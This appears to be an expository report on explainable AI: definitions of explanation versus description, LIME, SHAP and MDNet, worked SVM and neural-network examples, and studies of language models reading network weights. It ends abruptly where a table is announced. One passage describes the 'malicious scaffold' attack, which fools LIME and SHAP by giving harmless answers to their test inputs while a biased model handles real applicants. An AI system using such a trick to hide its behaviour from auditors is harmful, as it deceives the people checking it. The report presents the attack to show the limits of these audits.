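# Explanation and Description in Explainable AI

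## What can be stated exactly about a trained model

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning models, programs whose internal numbers are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 research articles and placed the field where AI overlaps with human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The earliest work they found added an explanation system to a program that helped doctors make diagnoses. Interest grew slowly until about 2010 and then quickly, largely because deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) was producing accurate models whose workings were very hard to follow.

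People want explanations for different reasons. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know what the decision was based on so she can contest it. An engineer wants to find and repair faults. A scientist may hope to learn something about the data that the model has picked up but no person has noticed. Vilone and Longo list all of these reasons. People also want explanations to help them decide whether to rely on a system at all. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an AI that tells a user to buy a stock. The user could rely on the AI's past record, but would probably also like to hear about the company's business, especially if the AI might have aims of its own.

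Three terms from the philosophy of science are useful for discussing such requests. Suppose a woman's loaf comes out flat, she asks a baker why, and he tells her that her yeast was dead. The flat loaf is the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained. The dead yeast is the *explanans*, the thing that explains it, and the woman is the *explainee*, the person the explanation is for. If the baker had told her only that the loaf weighed 740 grams and stood four centimetres high, he would have described it correctly without explaining why it was flat.

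*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) builds on this difference by defining explanation in AI as describing facts in such a way that a person understands something related to them. It uses the old terms a little differently. The explanandum is the fact that someone describes, such as a number inside a model, and the explanans is whatever the describing produces. The first question is therefore which facts about a model can be described.

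### Training, cost and gradient

A trained model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers have been set by training. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025) uses an example from particle physics. A detector with d sensors records a list of d energy readings, x, and the task is to tell whether an electron or a proton caused them. No one has a usable formula for this, but physicists have a simulator that can produce thousands of example readings with the right answer y (0 for an electron, 1 for a proton). The model is a function f(x; θ), where θ is all its adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. People often call all of them *weights*, though strictly the weights are the parameters that multiply something.

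Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is. This is the *cost*, or loss. A simple choice is the squared difference between the right answer and the output:

cost = (y − f(x; θ))²

Averaging this over all n training examples gives a single number, R(θ), which depends only on the parameters once the examples are fixed. Training is the search for parameters that make R(θ) small.

The search usually runs on *gradients*. Take one weight, raise it by a tiny amount, leave all the others alone, and see how much the average cost changes. The change in cost divided by the change in the weight is the slope for that weight. The gradient, written ∇R(θ), is the list of these slopes, one for each parameter. (In practice software gets them by calculus, without nudging anything.) Since the gradient points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, the procedure takes a small step the other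 way:

θ_new = θ_old − λ ∇R(θ_old)

Here λ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer then calculates the gradient at the new point and steps again, often many thousands of times. No one chooses the value of a particular weight, or has a reason for it beyond the fact that the cost went down.

People still make some of the choices. The electron–proton model returns a number, and someone has to pick a threshold above which the answer counts as "proton". Duarte and colleagues point out that moving this threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The model's decision can therefore depend on a number that training did not set.

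Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which is easy to confuse with the gradient with respect to the input. The input gradient measures how much the cost or the output changes when the weights stay fixed and the input changes slightly, for example in the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Many XAI methods use it because it shows which parts of an image the model is most sensitive to.

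### A linear support vector machine

A linear support vector machine, or SVM, sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The model predicts +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative. The points where f(x) = 0 form the *decision boundary*. This is a straight line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a *hyperplane*, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more than three.

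If a straight line can separate the two classes at all, then usually many lines can. The SVM takes the one with the widest empty strip around it. The edges of the strip are the lines f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1, and its width, the *margin*, is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list w taken as an arrow. A wide strip therefore means small weights, and training comes down to this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

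The condition says that every example must lie on its own side of the boundary and outside the strip. Duarte and colleagues note that the problem has exactly one solution, so the same data always give the same boundary. (When no line separates the classes, a common variant lets examples break the condition at a price, the *hinge loss*, which is 1 − y f(x) when that is positive and zero otherwise.)

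The training examples that sit exactly on the edges of the strip are the *support vectors*. They hold the boundary in place. One could throw away all the other examples and train again, and, as *Large-Scale Sequential Learning for Recommender and Engineering Systems* (2022) points out, the result would be the same. The support vectors even give a second way to write the model. *Performance and optimization of support vector machines in high-energy physics classification problems* (2016) sets out a form in which the prediction for a new input u is a sum over the support vectors alone:

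f(u) = Σₖ αₖ yₖ (xₖ·u) + b

Each αₖ is a positive number that training finds for support vector k. The first formula uses weights and the second uses stored training examples, but they return the same output for every input. So this small model has at least two complete and correct descriptions, and a person might well learn more from one than from the other.

### A small neural network

A neural network does its arithmetic in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers u and returns another list:

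layer(u) = σ(Wu + b)

W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, the *biases*. Each number that comes out belongs to one *unit*, or neuron, which has its own row of weights and its own bias. So far this is a row of linear formulas like the one in the SVM. The difference lies in σ, the *activation function*, which bends the result. The most common one for networks with many layers is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without such a bend, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) reads in full:

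f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Even a network that is tiny by the standards of 2026 contains many numbers. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained one to recognise handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. Including a bias for each hidden and output unit, it has 26,506 parameters. It classifies 96.7% of its test images correctly.

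Unlike training an SVM, training a network also has no single guaranteed solution. Two runs that start from different random numbers will normally end with different weights, even if the two networks perform about equally well.

### The exact facts

Anyone who has the model's file, and for some facts the data as well, can state the following about the two kinds of model.

| Fact | Linear SVM | Neural network |
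| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | one weighted sum and a constant | number of layers, units per layer, activation functions |
| Parameters | w and b | every entry of every W and b |
| Output for a given input | f(x) and its sign | the numbers from the last layer, and from every layer before it |
| Cost on a labelled example | hinge loss, or 0 | whatever cost the training used |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | w, the same for every input | changes from one input to another |
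| Examples that fix the boundary | the support vectors and their αₖ | no direct counterpart |

Palacio and colleagues give much the same list and call its entries "concrete, undisputed facts", provided the software has no bugs. That seems right, with three qualifications. Computers round numbers, and ReLU's slope is undefined at exactly zero, so software picks a value by convention. The loss on an example also depends on the label someone gave it. If someone has labelled a photograph of a wolf "dog", the software will correctly compute a high loss for a model that answers "wolf".

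Neither the table nor the weights contain the meaning of the inputs and outputs. The digit network's file holds ten outputs in a certain order, but the convention that the fourth stands for "3" came from the people who labelled the images.

### Every number known, and still no answer

The digit network misclassified roughly 330 of its 10,000 test images. Suppose one of them is a 9 that it classified as a 4. The network's makers can print all 26,506 parameters, the value of every hidden unit for that image, the cost and both gradients. They can run the image again a thousand times and get the same result, or change a single weight and see how the output changes. After all this, they still won't know why the network classified the 9 as a 4, or which other 9s it will misclassify in the same way.

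For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the odd thing about the subject is that researchers have perfect measurements, which are the hard part in most sciences, and still lack understanding, like a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe without understanding it. Researchers know essentially everything about how the network carries out its multiplications, but often very little about the method those multiplications implement.

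The difficulty may be only that no person can hold 26,506 numbers in mind. This became testable in November 2026, when researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could tell what a small network was for from its raw weights. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game for four game-playing networks in every run, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

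The weights of one kind of network have been fully translated into something a person can follow. Astra had itself written the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5, working separately and without running the network, each turned those weights back into a short program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the researchers tried. The programs also showed that two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network does not use any information about the bricks.

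But that network was designed around a plan, not trained. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights. Astra recovered the layout of the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games work. In all three runs, it recognised Whac-A-Mole from the nine holes but said the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to whack one.

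*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) found a similar split on a larger scale. Astra was given 1,461 problems about small networks and could write programs to analyse the weights. It solved all 448 problems whose answers are determined by the weights alone, such as finding the highest output a network can reach within a given range of inputs. It solved 514 of the 742 problems whose answers depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs. Of its 243 failures overall, 241 involved trained weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani adjusted the difficulty to Astra during the study, so the percentages matter less than which problems it failed.

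A smaller experiment suggests one reason. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some image-recognition networks, with no tools and no names for the outputs. One network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals. Ahmed had moved the vehicles to different outputs, and Claude still correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. But it then named those four according to the dataset's usual order and got every name wrong. It also mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs with one model, but the naming mistake is hardly surprising, because the weights don't include the names of the classes. To understand what a trained network is doing, a reader also needs to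 know something about the world it learned from, which even an exact list of its weights leaves out.

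## The definition and how its authors reached it

Palacio and colleagues presented *XAI Handbook* at a computer vision conference workshop in October 2021. They complained that nearly every new paper in the field relied on its own idea of an explanation, so no one could say whether one method did better than another. The same problem had already affected the neighbouring field of adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people can't see but that make a model misclassify it. Researchers there had not agreed on what counted as an attack or what an attacker was allowed to know, and many of the defences they proposed soon proved useless.

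### Definitions that don't match

To show the problem, Palacio and colleagues collected definitions from twelve works. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1986 that someone who explains an event tries to pass on information about its causal history. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the method SHAP in 2017, called an explanation an interpretable approximation of a complex model. Montavon and colleagues defined it as a collection of features that contributed to a decision. Under these definitions, an explanation could be a message from one person to another, a second model, or a list of features. Some authors also used different words for the same thing. Biran and Cotton defined interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and Dam and colleagues gave almost the same definition for explanation.

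Most of the six reference works in the comparison describe an explanation as a statement that makes something clear. Five of the six define interpretation with the word "explain" or "explanation", so their definitions don't help distinguish the two terms. The exception is Wikipedia's entry on philosophical interpretation, which defines the term as assigning meanings to concepts, symbols or objects. Palacio and colleagues based their own definition of interpretation on that entry.

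The definition omits causes by design, although several of the collected definitions mention them. People also ask for non-causal explanations, and some non-causal findings are useful. For example, learning that a model is unfair can be reason enough not to use it, even if no one knows what made it unfair.

### From describing facts to helping someone understand

Palacio and colleagues start from dictionary definitions of an explanation as a statement. They reason that a statement describes something that already exists, so to explain is to describe. They use *explanation* only for the process of describing and call its product the *explanans*.

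They next restrict what a person may describe. The definition would be circular if the explanandum itself needed explaining, so they require it to be "factual and axiomatic", meaning self-evidently true. They find suitable facts in the numbers and equations that make up a model. "Axiomatic" seems too strong, since it isn't self-evident that a certain weight is 0.37, though anyone with the model file can look it up. The argument requires only facts that people can check without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

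Because of this requirement, the Handbook uses the old terms in an unusual way. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) uses them in the ordinary way, so the explanandum might be a prediction and the explanans a part of the input that made a difference to it. In the Handbook's terms, a gradient can be the explanandum and a heatmap drawn from it the explanans. But hardly anyone looks at a heatmap to have the gradient explained. People want to know, for example, why the network mistook a 9 for a 4, and the Handbook has to introduce that question in some other way.

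The steps so far give a first definition: "An explanation is the process of describing one or more facts." By this definition, printing all 26,506 parameters of the digit network would explain the network. Palacio and colleagues therefore return to the dictionaries, most of which mention making something clear or understandable, and add a purpose to the definition. The description must now be "such that it facilitates the understanding of aspects related to said facts". They add in brackets that the understanding must be a human's.

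The word "aspects" allows for two kinds of understanding. A person may understand the fact itself, for example where in an image the gradient is large. She may also use the fact to understand something else, such as how a large gradient relates to a feature the network has learned to detect. With both kinds included, the definition again covers her question about the 9.

They also use the input gradient as an example of how describing can help. For the digit network, the gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Most people would learn nothing from the numbers printed in a column, but laying them over the image as colours can show which strokes the network is most sensitive to. Both versions are equally true and contain the same facts, so under the revised definition only their usefulness to a reader can make one an explanation and the other a mere description.

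### Interpretation, and three questions about any method

A coloured image is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether red means high or low. Palacio and colleagues say people need a "contract" about how to read such symbols, and they define interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". Even reading a prediction requires such a contract. The digit network returns ten numbers, and people have agreed to treat the position of the largest as the network's answer.

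Palacio and colleagues also count much bolder claims as interpretation. One of their examples is the claim that high scores for the pixels on a chicken's beak show that the model has detected the beak and connects it with the class "chicken". This is a hypothesis that can be true or false, whereas using red rather than blue in a colour key is only a convention. They accept that people can contest an assigned meaning as they would any scientific statement, but they call both the convention and the hypothesis "interpretation".

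They compare methods by asking what, how and why. The *what* is the method's input and output. The *how* is the way the method gets from one to the other, not the way the model arrives at its prediction, which XAI methods are supposed to find out. They consider the *why* optional, and it depends on how people interpret the output. A method answers a why-question if the meaning people assign to its output includes a causal link, but not if that meaning is only a correlation.

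### LIME, SHAP and MDNet

Palacio and colleagues test these questions on three methods. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, are among the most widely used attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

LIME deals with one input at a time. Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "husky". LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches hidden, runs them all through the network, and then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. The formula is called a *surrogate*, because it stands in for the network near that one photograph:

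h(z′) = β₀ + β₁z′₁ + β₂z′₂ + … + β_M z′_M

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the coefficient βᵢ is the patch's score. If the patches showing snow get high scores and those showing the dog get low ones, a developer may suspect that the network has learned to recognise snow.

SHAP uses a formula of the same form but sets the coefficients with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a bank's model gives a young woman with a good income a 60% chance of repaying a loan. To leave out a feature, SHAP fills in values from other people's records and averages the model's outputs, so the scores depend on whose records it uses. Suppose the average is 30% with both her age and income left out, 50% with only her income included, and 20% with only her age included. If income is added first, it raises the output by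 20 points, and age then raises it by 10. If age is added first, it lowers the output by 10 points, and income then raises it by 40. Averaging over the two orders gives income a score of +30 and age a score of 0, which add up to the 30-point difference between 30% and 60%.

But the model does use her age. It changed the output in both orders, but in opposite directions. A feature the model ignored would also score 0, so a person could wrongly read the 0 as "age played no part", even though SHAP calculated it correctly.

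MDNet was designed in 2017 to diagnose bladder cancer from medical images. It writes a diagnosis in words and, for each word, produces a 14 × 14 grid of weights that doctors can lay over the image to see where the model's "attention" was. The part of the network that produces these weights is trained along with the rest, so the supposed explanation is part of the model's own output.

| Question | LIME | SHAP | MDNet |
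| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | input and prediction | input and prediction | activations inside the model |
| What comes out | coefficients of a linear surrogate | coefficients of a linear surrogate | a grid of attention weights for each word |
| How | alter the input, query the model, fit the surrogate | the same, with extra conditions on the surrogate | train an attention module with the model |
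| Why (causal meaning) | none | none | none |
| Other meaning | influence of a feature near this input | average contribution of a feature | where the model attended as it wrote a word |

Palacio and colleagues deny that LIME and SHAP have a causal meaning, because both methods query the model on altered inputs that may not resemble real data, and because the surrogate is never an exact copy of the model. For MDNet, they cite a dispute over whether attention weights show what a model relied on. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, go further and write that research has disproved the common interpretation that a larger attention weight means a more important part of the input.

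The verdict on LIME and SHAP seems a little too strict. If someone hides a patch of an image and the output changes, then hiding the patch caused the change, however strange the altered image looks. Palacio and colleagues themselves say both methods rely mainly on counterfactual analysis, which means considering what would have happened otherwise. It is much less clear that a coefficient summarizing hundreds of these tests gives the cause of the network's answer to the original photograph, which is usually what people want to know.

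### Understanding achieved or only intended

The revised definition depends on the word "facilitates", which its authors use in two ways. They write that explanations must describe facts "in a way that ultimately leads to understanding", which suggests that an explanation has to produce understanding. But they also discuss what an explanation needs in order to "fulfill its goal", which suggests that it could help nobody and still be an explanation. They even describe an interpretation's fit with what the explainee already has in mind as desirable but not indispensable, since a good fit only speeds up her understanding.

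Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, had already required that an explanation produce understanding. For them, something explains X to a group only if working through it makes any representative member of the group understand X. Their example is a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the log doesn't explain the detour to an ordinary driver. A symbol on the map marking the accident might. The driver must also actually understand, not just feel that she does. On this view, a heatmap has to be tested before anyone knows whether it is an explanation, and the answer can differ from one group to another.

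In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) calls a result explainable if someone can give another person an account of it that is meant to make it understandable. Zhong holds that only experiments can show whether that person has understood. This definition lets a designer call something an explanation before anyone has tested it. But it sets a very low bar, because a developer who prints out a model's weights, intending to make the model understandable, has then explained it.

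Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four definitions from software engineering. One requires an explanation to make people understand, and another requires only that it contribute to their understanding. Leue et al. choose "contributes" because a single piece of information rarely settles a question and people usually go on asking. "Facilitates" probably means much the same, that the describing has to make understanding easier but needn't complete it. Intending to help someone understand wouldn't be enough, because the describing must have that effect.

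Leue and colleagues then add that the information must be provably correct and its contribution measurable. They admit that neither is necessary for something to be an explanation, so their final version in effect defines a good explanation.

### Which step produces the understanding

Under the revised definition, a description is an explanation only if it helps someone understand. A heatmap without a key helps hardly anyone, but the key is part of interpretation, which assigns meaning to an explanation that already exists. Taken literally, this is circular, because the heatmap has to be interpreted before it counts as an explanation, but only an explanation can be interpreted.

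Palacio and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and their advice on testing makes it worse. They recommend automatic tests mainly for explanations and tests with people for interpretations, because interpretations are what "ultimately affect human understanding". If so, it is hard to see why their definition of explanation mentions understanding.

One way out is to make interpretation a part of explanation, as Rizzo and colleagues do. They start with *evidence*, any objective information from the model, such as its weights or gradients. An interpretation is a function g that gives the evidence a meaning, and the explanation is what comes out:

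E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

where e is the evidence, x the input, ŷ the prediction and M the model. The same evidence can then lead to different explanations, depending on how people interpret it. Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about what the evidence does in the model, which someone should be able to test. Their evidence is close to what this report calls description, and there is no circle, because evidence doesn't have to be an explanation before someone interprets it. They do, however, require an explanation to answer a why-question, which Palacio and colleagues had made optional.

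### Why fidelity is not guaranteed

In 2018, the machine learning researchers Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked that explanations have *fidelity*, meaning that they preserve the relevant information. Palacio and colleagues say their framework guarantees this because an explanation starts from undisputed facts and applies a well-defined function to them. This doesn't follow, because a well-defined function can discard all the relevant information, for example by turning every input and prediction into a blank page.

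Their own doubts about surrogates support the same point. They report that networks with a "malicious scaffold" easily fool LIME and SHAP. This works because the altered inputs these methods use often look unnatural. An attacker can build a system that recognises such inputs and gives them harmless answers, but uses a biased model for real loan applicants. LIME would then start from true facts (the system's actual outputs), run without a bug, and still give a false picture of how the system treats applicants.

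"In the formula fitted to these outputs, income has the coefficient 0.3" is a true description, while "The model decided mainly on income" is a claim about the model that may be false. Rizzo and colleagues hold that evidence has no meaning by itself, so only an interpretation can be judged on how well it matches the model. That seems the better view. The Handbook's framework can guarantee that the starting facts are true, but someone still has to check the interpretation. Palacio and colleagues describe one such check elsewhere in the paper, removing a feature that the method identifies as important and seeing whether the prediction gets worse.

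### Uptake since 2021

The Handbook has not settled the field's vocabulary. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and universities, seven of whom said that "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing.

The clearest adoption comes partly from the same group. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic tests for XAI methods, announce that they will keep to the Handbook's terminology, and two of them, Lucieri and Dengel, had helped to write it. But the words no longer mean quite the same. The explanandum is now usually a model or its decision, for example a network's classification of an image. The explanation is an algorithm, such as GradCAM, which makes heatmaps with the help of gradients, and the heatmap is the explanans. In mathematical terms, they write, an explanation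 is a function:

explanation: explanandum → explanans

Dembinsky and colleagues still name understanding as the goal of XAI, but an algorithm no longer has to help anyone understand in order to count as an explanation, because a function gives the same result whether or not anyone looks at it. In practice this takes them back to the first definition, which required only a description. The choice suits a review of tests that run without people. They also don't assume that an explanation is faithful to the model. They point out that when a heatmap looks wrong, a person can't tell whether the model relied on the wrong part of the image or the method misrepresented what the model relied on.

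Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) had already left the human out in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, although they quote the revised definition and write that their own incorporates it. Their definition uses category theory, a very general mathematics of processes. It treats an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, such as "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane", or a mathematical structure that gives such sentences their meaning. These sentences can describe facts, but the formalism doesn't require them to help anybody, and the paper leaves "understandability" for later work. Their definition therefore covers the first definition but not the revised one. The paper also dismisses the classification of methods by what, how and why as subjective.

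*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, argues that existing definitions of interpretability give no formal way to check whether a model meets them. The Handbook's "facilitates the understanding" has the same problem, since the Handbook offers no measure of it. The paper's own proposal starts from the condition that a model is interpretable to a person only if she can form a mental version of it that gives the same outputs. Checking this case by case is hopeless even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible images. The paper adds that correct predictions aren't enough, since a person may get every output right without understanding how the model works inside.

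The most recent proposal is Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations, or GFGE, from October 2026. Zhong treats interpreting and explaining as different activities. Interpreting is "sense-reading", making sense of information one receives, and explaining is "sense-giving", conveying a meaning to someone else. An analyst first interprets the data, the model and its outputs. She then explains them to another person, who has to interpret her account and may understand it differently from how she meant it. Interpretation therefore comes both before and after explanation, so the two don't have to follow a fixed order as they do in the Handbook.

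The framework sorts the steps of a method into five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, further analysis, and assembling the final account. In LIME, turning the features into readable form belongs to the data role. Altering the input and fitting the surrogate are further analysis, and presenting the coefficients belongs to the final account. The model role stays empty because LIME doesn't use the model's internals. The framework also records each claim's source, assumptions and limitations, so a loan applicant who hears that her income mattered most could trace that claim to a surrogate. Zhong sorted all the methods alone, and other people might sort them differently. Zhong warns that fitting a method into the framework doesn't establish that its explanations are correct or that anyone understands them.

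## Describing and explaining weights, cost values and support vectors

Palacio and colleagues list weights, cost values and support vectors among the facts that someone can describe. Models small enough to work out by hand make it easiest to see what a reader gets from each.

### A support vector machine with four training examples

Take four training examples with two inputs each. The positive ones are (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The closest pair from opposite classes is (3, 1) and (1, 1). These lie 2 apart, so no empty strip between the classes can be wider than 2. The strip from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 3 is exactly that wide, so the SVM chooses it, and (3, 1) and (1, 1) are the support vectors. Each gets the coefficient α = 0.5, and the constant b is −2. Written with support vectors, the model is:

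f(x) = 0.5(3x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 2

The x₂ terms cancel, which leaves the weights w = (1, 0) and the short form:

f(x) = x₁ − 2

Both formulas are exact, but only the short form shows at a glance that x₂ makes no difference. In the longer form, x₂ appears twice, and a reader has to do the algebra to find this out.

The model now receives a new input, (1.5, 9), whose true label is +1. The output is f = −0.5, so the model incorrectly predicts −1. The hinge loss is 1 − (+1)(−0.5) = 1.5, and its gradient with respect to the input is (−1, 0).

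A reader unfamiliar with the hinge loss can't tell whether 1.5 is a lot. She needs to know that a loss of 0 means the example is on the correct side of the boundary and outside the strip, a loss between 0 and 1 means it is on the correct side but inside the strip, and a loss above 1 means it is on the wrong side. She can then work out from the 1.5 that the model is wrong and that the input lies half a unit past the boundary. If the true label were −1, the same output would give a loss of only 0.5.

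The gradient is even easier to misread. It is the gradient of the cost, so the −1 means that raising x₁ lowers the cost and moves the output towards the right answer. Someone who mistook it for the gradient of the output, which is (1, 0), would think that raising x₁ lowers the output, when it raises it.

So far the inputs have no meaning. Suppose each example is a tulip bulb, x₁ is the number of months it spent in the cold, x₂ is its planting depth in centimetres, and +1 means that it flowered. The model then predicts that a bulb will flower if it has had more than two months of cold, whatever its planting depth. The new bulb had only six weeks of cold but flowered. A gardener can now see why the model was wrong, and that it would have been right if the bulb had had just over two more weeks of cold.

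The support vectors are a bulb that had three months of cold and flowered and a bulb that had one month and didn't, both planted 1 cm deep. They help with a different question, why the model ignores depth. The two bulbs that fix the boundary had the same depth, so depth couldn't help to separate them. One can check this by training again without (3, 1). The closest opposite pair is then (4, 2) and (1, 1), and the model becomes:

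f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 1.8

Depth now affects the score, and the new bulb scores 0.9 + 1.8 − 1.8 = 0.9, so the model correctly predicts that it will flower. The mistake therefore depended on a single training bulb, and nobody could have learned this from w and b.

Depth may still matter to tulips. The training bulbs that flowered were planted 1 and 2 cm deep, and those that didn't were planted 1 and 0 cm deep, so the deeper ones did slightly better. "Depth makes no difference" is true of the model, but a reader could easily take it as advice about planting.

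### A network with six weights

The second model is a neural network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Its six weights are (1, −1) into the first unit, (−1, 1) into the second, and 1 and 1 from the units to the output. All the biases are zero. When x₁ is larger, the first unit returns the difference and the second returns 0. When x₂ is larger, the first returns 0 and the second returns the difference. So the output is always |x₁ − x₂|, and one can describe the whole network as measuring how far apart the inputs are.

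The six weights already imply everything in that sentence about the outputs. But with the sentence, a reader can predict the output for (5, 2), (2, 5) and (1005, 1002) without multiplying anything, and see that swapping the inputs, or adding the same amount to both, doesn't change the output.

The sentence also remains true when the weights change without changing the function. For example, doubling the weights into the first unit, to (2, −2), and halving the weight out of it, to 0.5, leaves the function the same, because ReLU returns twice as much when its input doubles and the halved weight undoes this. Any positive factor works in place of 2. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out that this gives a continuous family of weight settings with the same function and the same loss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists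 other changes that preserve the function: reordering the units, copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero.

After the doubling, "the largest weights in this network lead into the first unit" accurately describes the file, but it doesn't explain what the network does, because someone could have doubled the second unit's weights instead. The gradient with respect to the input doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the function the network computes.

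The short sentence also leaves things out. Working out what would happen without the second unit requires the weights, which show that the network would return x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The sentence also depends on what the inputs are, since "how far apart" hardly means anything if one is a temperature and the other a price.

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose that explaining part of a model requires a hypothesis about what that part does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. In this example, the hypothesis is "it measures how far apart the inputs are", and the evidence is the argument about which input is larger. They don't count attribution scores as explanations by themselves, because a list of scores can support a claim about how the model behaves but doesn't contain one. By the same reasoning, the six weights are evidence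 for the hypothesis rather than an explanation by themselves.

Merry and colleagues also ask for an account of how the parts combine, using linear regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs, as an example. With five inputs, it is enough to give the five weights and say that the contributions add up. With 10,000 inputs, saying this is still true, but they call it "explanatorily vacuous". It may help to sort the inputs into meaningful groups, if there are any. They did this for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They explained each of its 12 predictors (an extra year of age, for example, raises the risk by about 7–8%) and then combined the predictors into four groups, such as demographics and treatment effects.

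Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. They call a model *explainable* only if some explanation of it is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and meets its purpose. A failed explanation is therefore still an explanation, but it doesn't make the model explainable. Their formal test is weaker than this definition. It checks that every part and every combination has a verified account, and they admit that the empty sentence about 10,000 inputs would pass. They have to consider the audience again to rule it out.

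### Weights as explanandum and as explanans

In the Handbook, weights are an explanandum. In the older usage of the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, the explanandum would be the prediction about the tulip bulb, and the weights would be part of the explanans. The explanation would be that the model computes x₁ − 2, the bulb had 1.5 months of cold, and the result is negative, so the model predicts no flower.

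In the tulip model, the same fact can explain or be explained. The weights help to explain the prediction. If someone asks why the weights are (1, 0), the support vectors and the rule that the SVM takes the widest strip together explain them. The same person could then ask why those particular bulbs were in the data. What needs explaining depends on the question, so calling the weights "the explanandum" in every case is misleading.

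In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König blame much of the confusion in the field on papers that leave the explanandum unclear. They want researchers to start from a purpose, let it determine the explanandum, and then say what is supposed to explain it and how the two are connected. Their examples of explananda are the model's prediction, the real quantity it is meant to predict, and an element inside the model. Their explanantia include the model's inputs, the real-world properties those inputs record, the training data, and elements inside the model.

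It is easy to overlook the difference between the prediction and the real quantity. One line of arithmetic fully answers "Why did the model predict that this bulb wouldn't flower?" But "Why did the bulb flower?" is a question about tulips, and the model, which got this bulb wrong, doesn't help answer it. Freiesleben and König also want authors to tell readers what high, near-zero and negative values mean. The minus sign in the gradient (−1, 0), for example, needs such an explanation.

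Even a single prediction can have several explanantia. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes methods that trace an output to input features, to training data, or to components of the model. For the misjudged bulb, these methods would give three correct and compatible answers: its six weeks of cold, the training bulb (3, 1), and the model's weights, which include a zero for depth.

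Some researchers want the weights themselves explained, in the ordinary sense. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small language model with 67 million parameters and split its tables of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any given stretch of text. But they write that they ultimately want a short description of the computation. They use a short description of the weights that take part in it as a stand-in, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

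The table compares the candidates by the question that each can answer.

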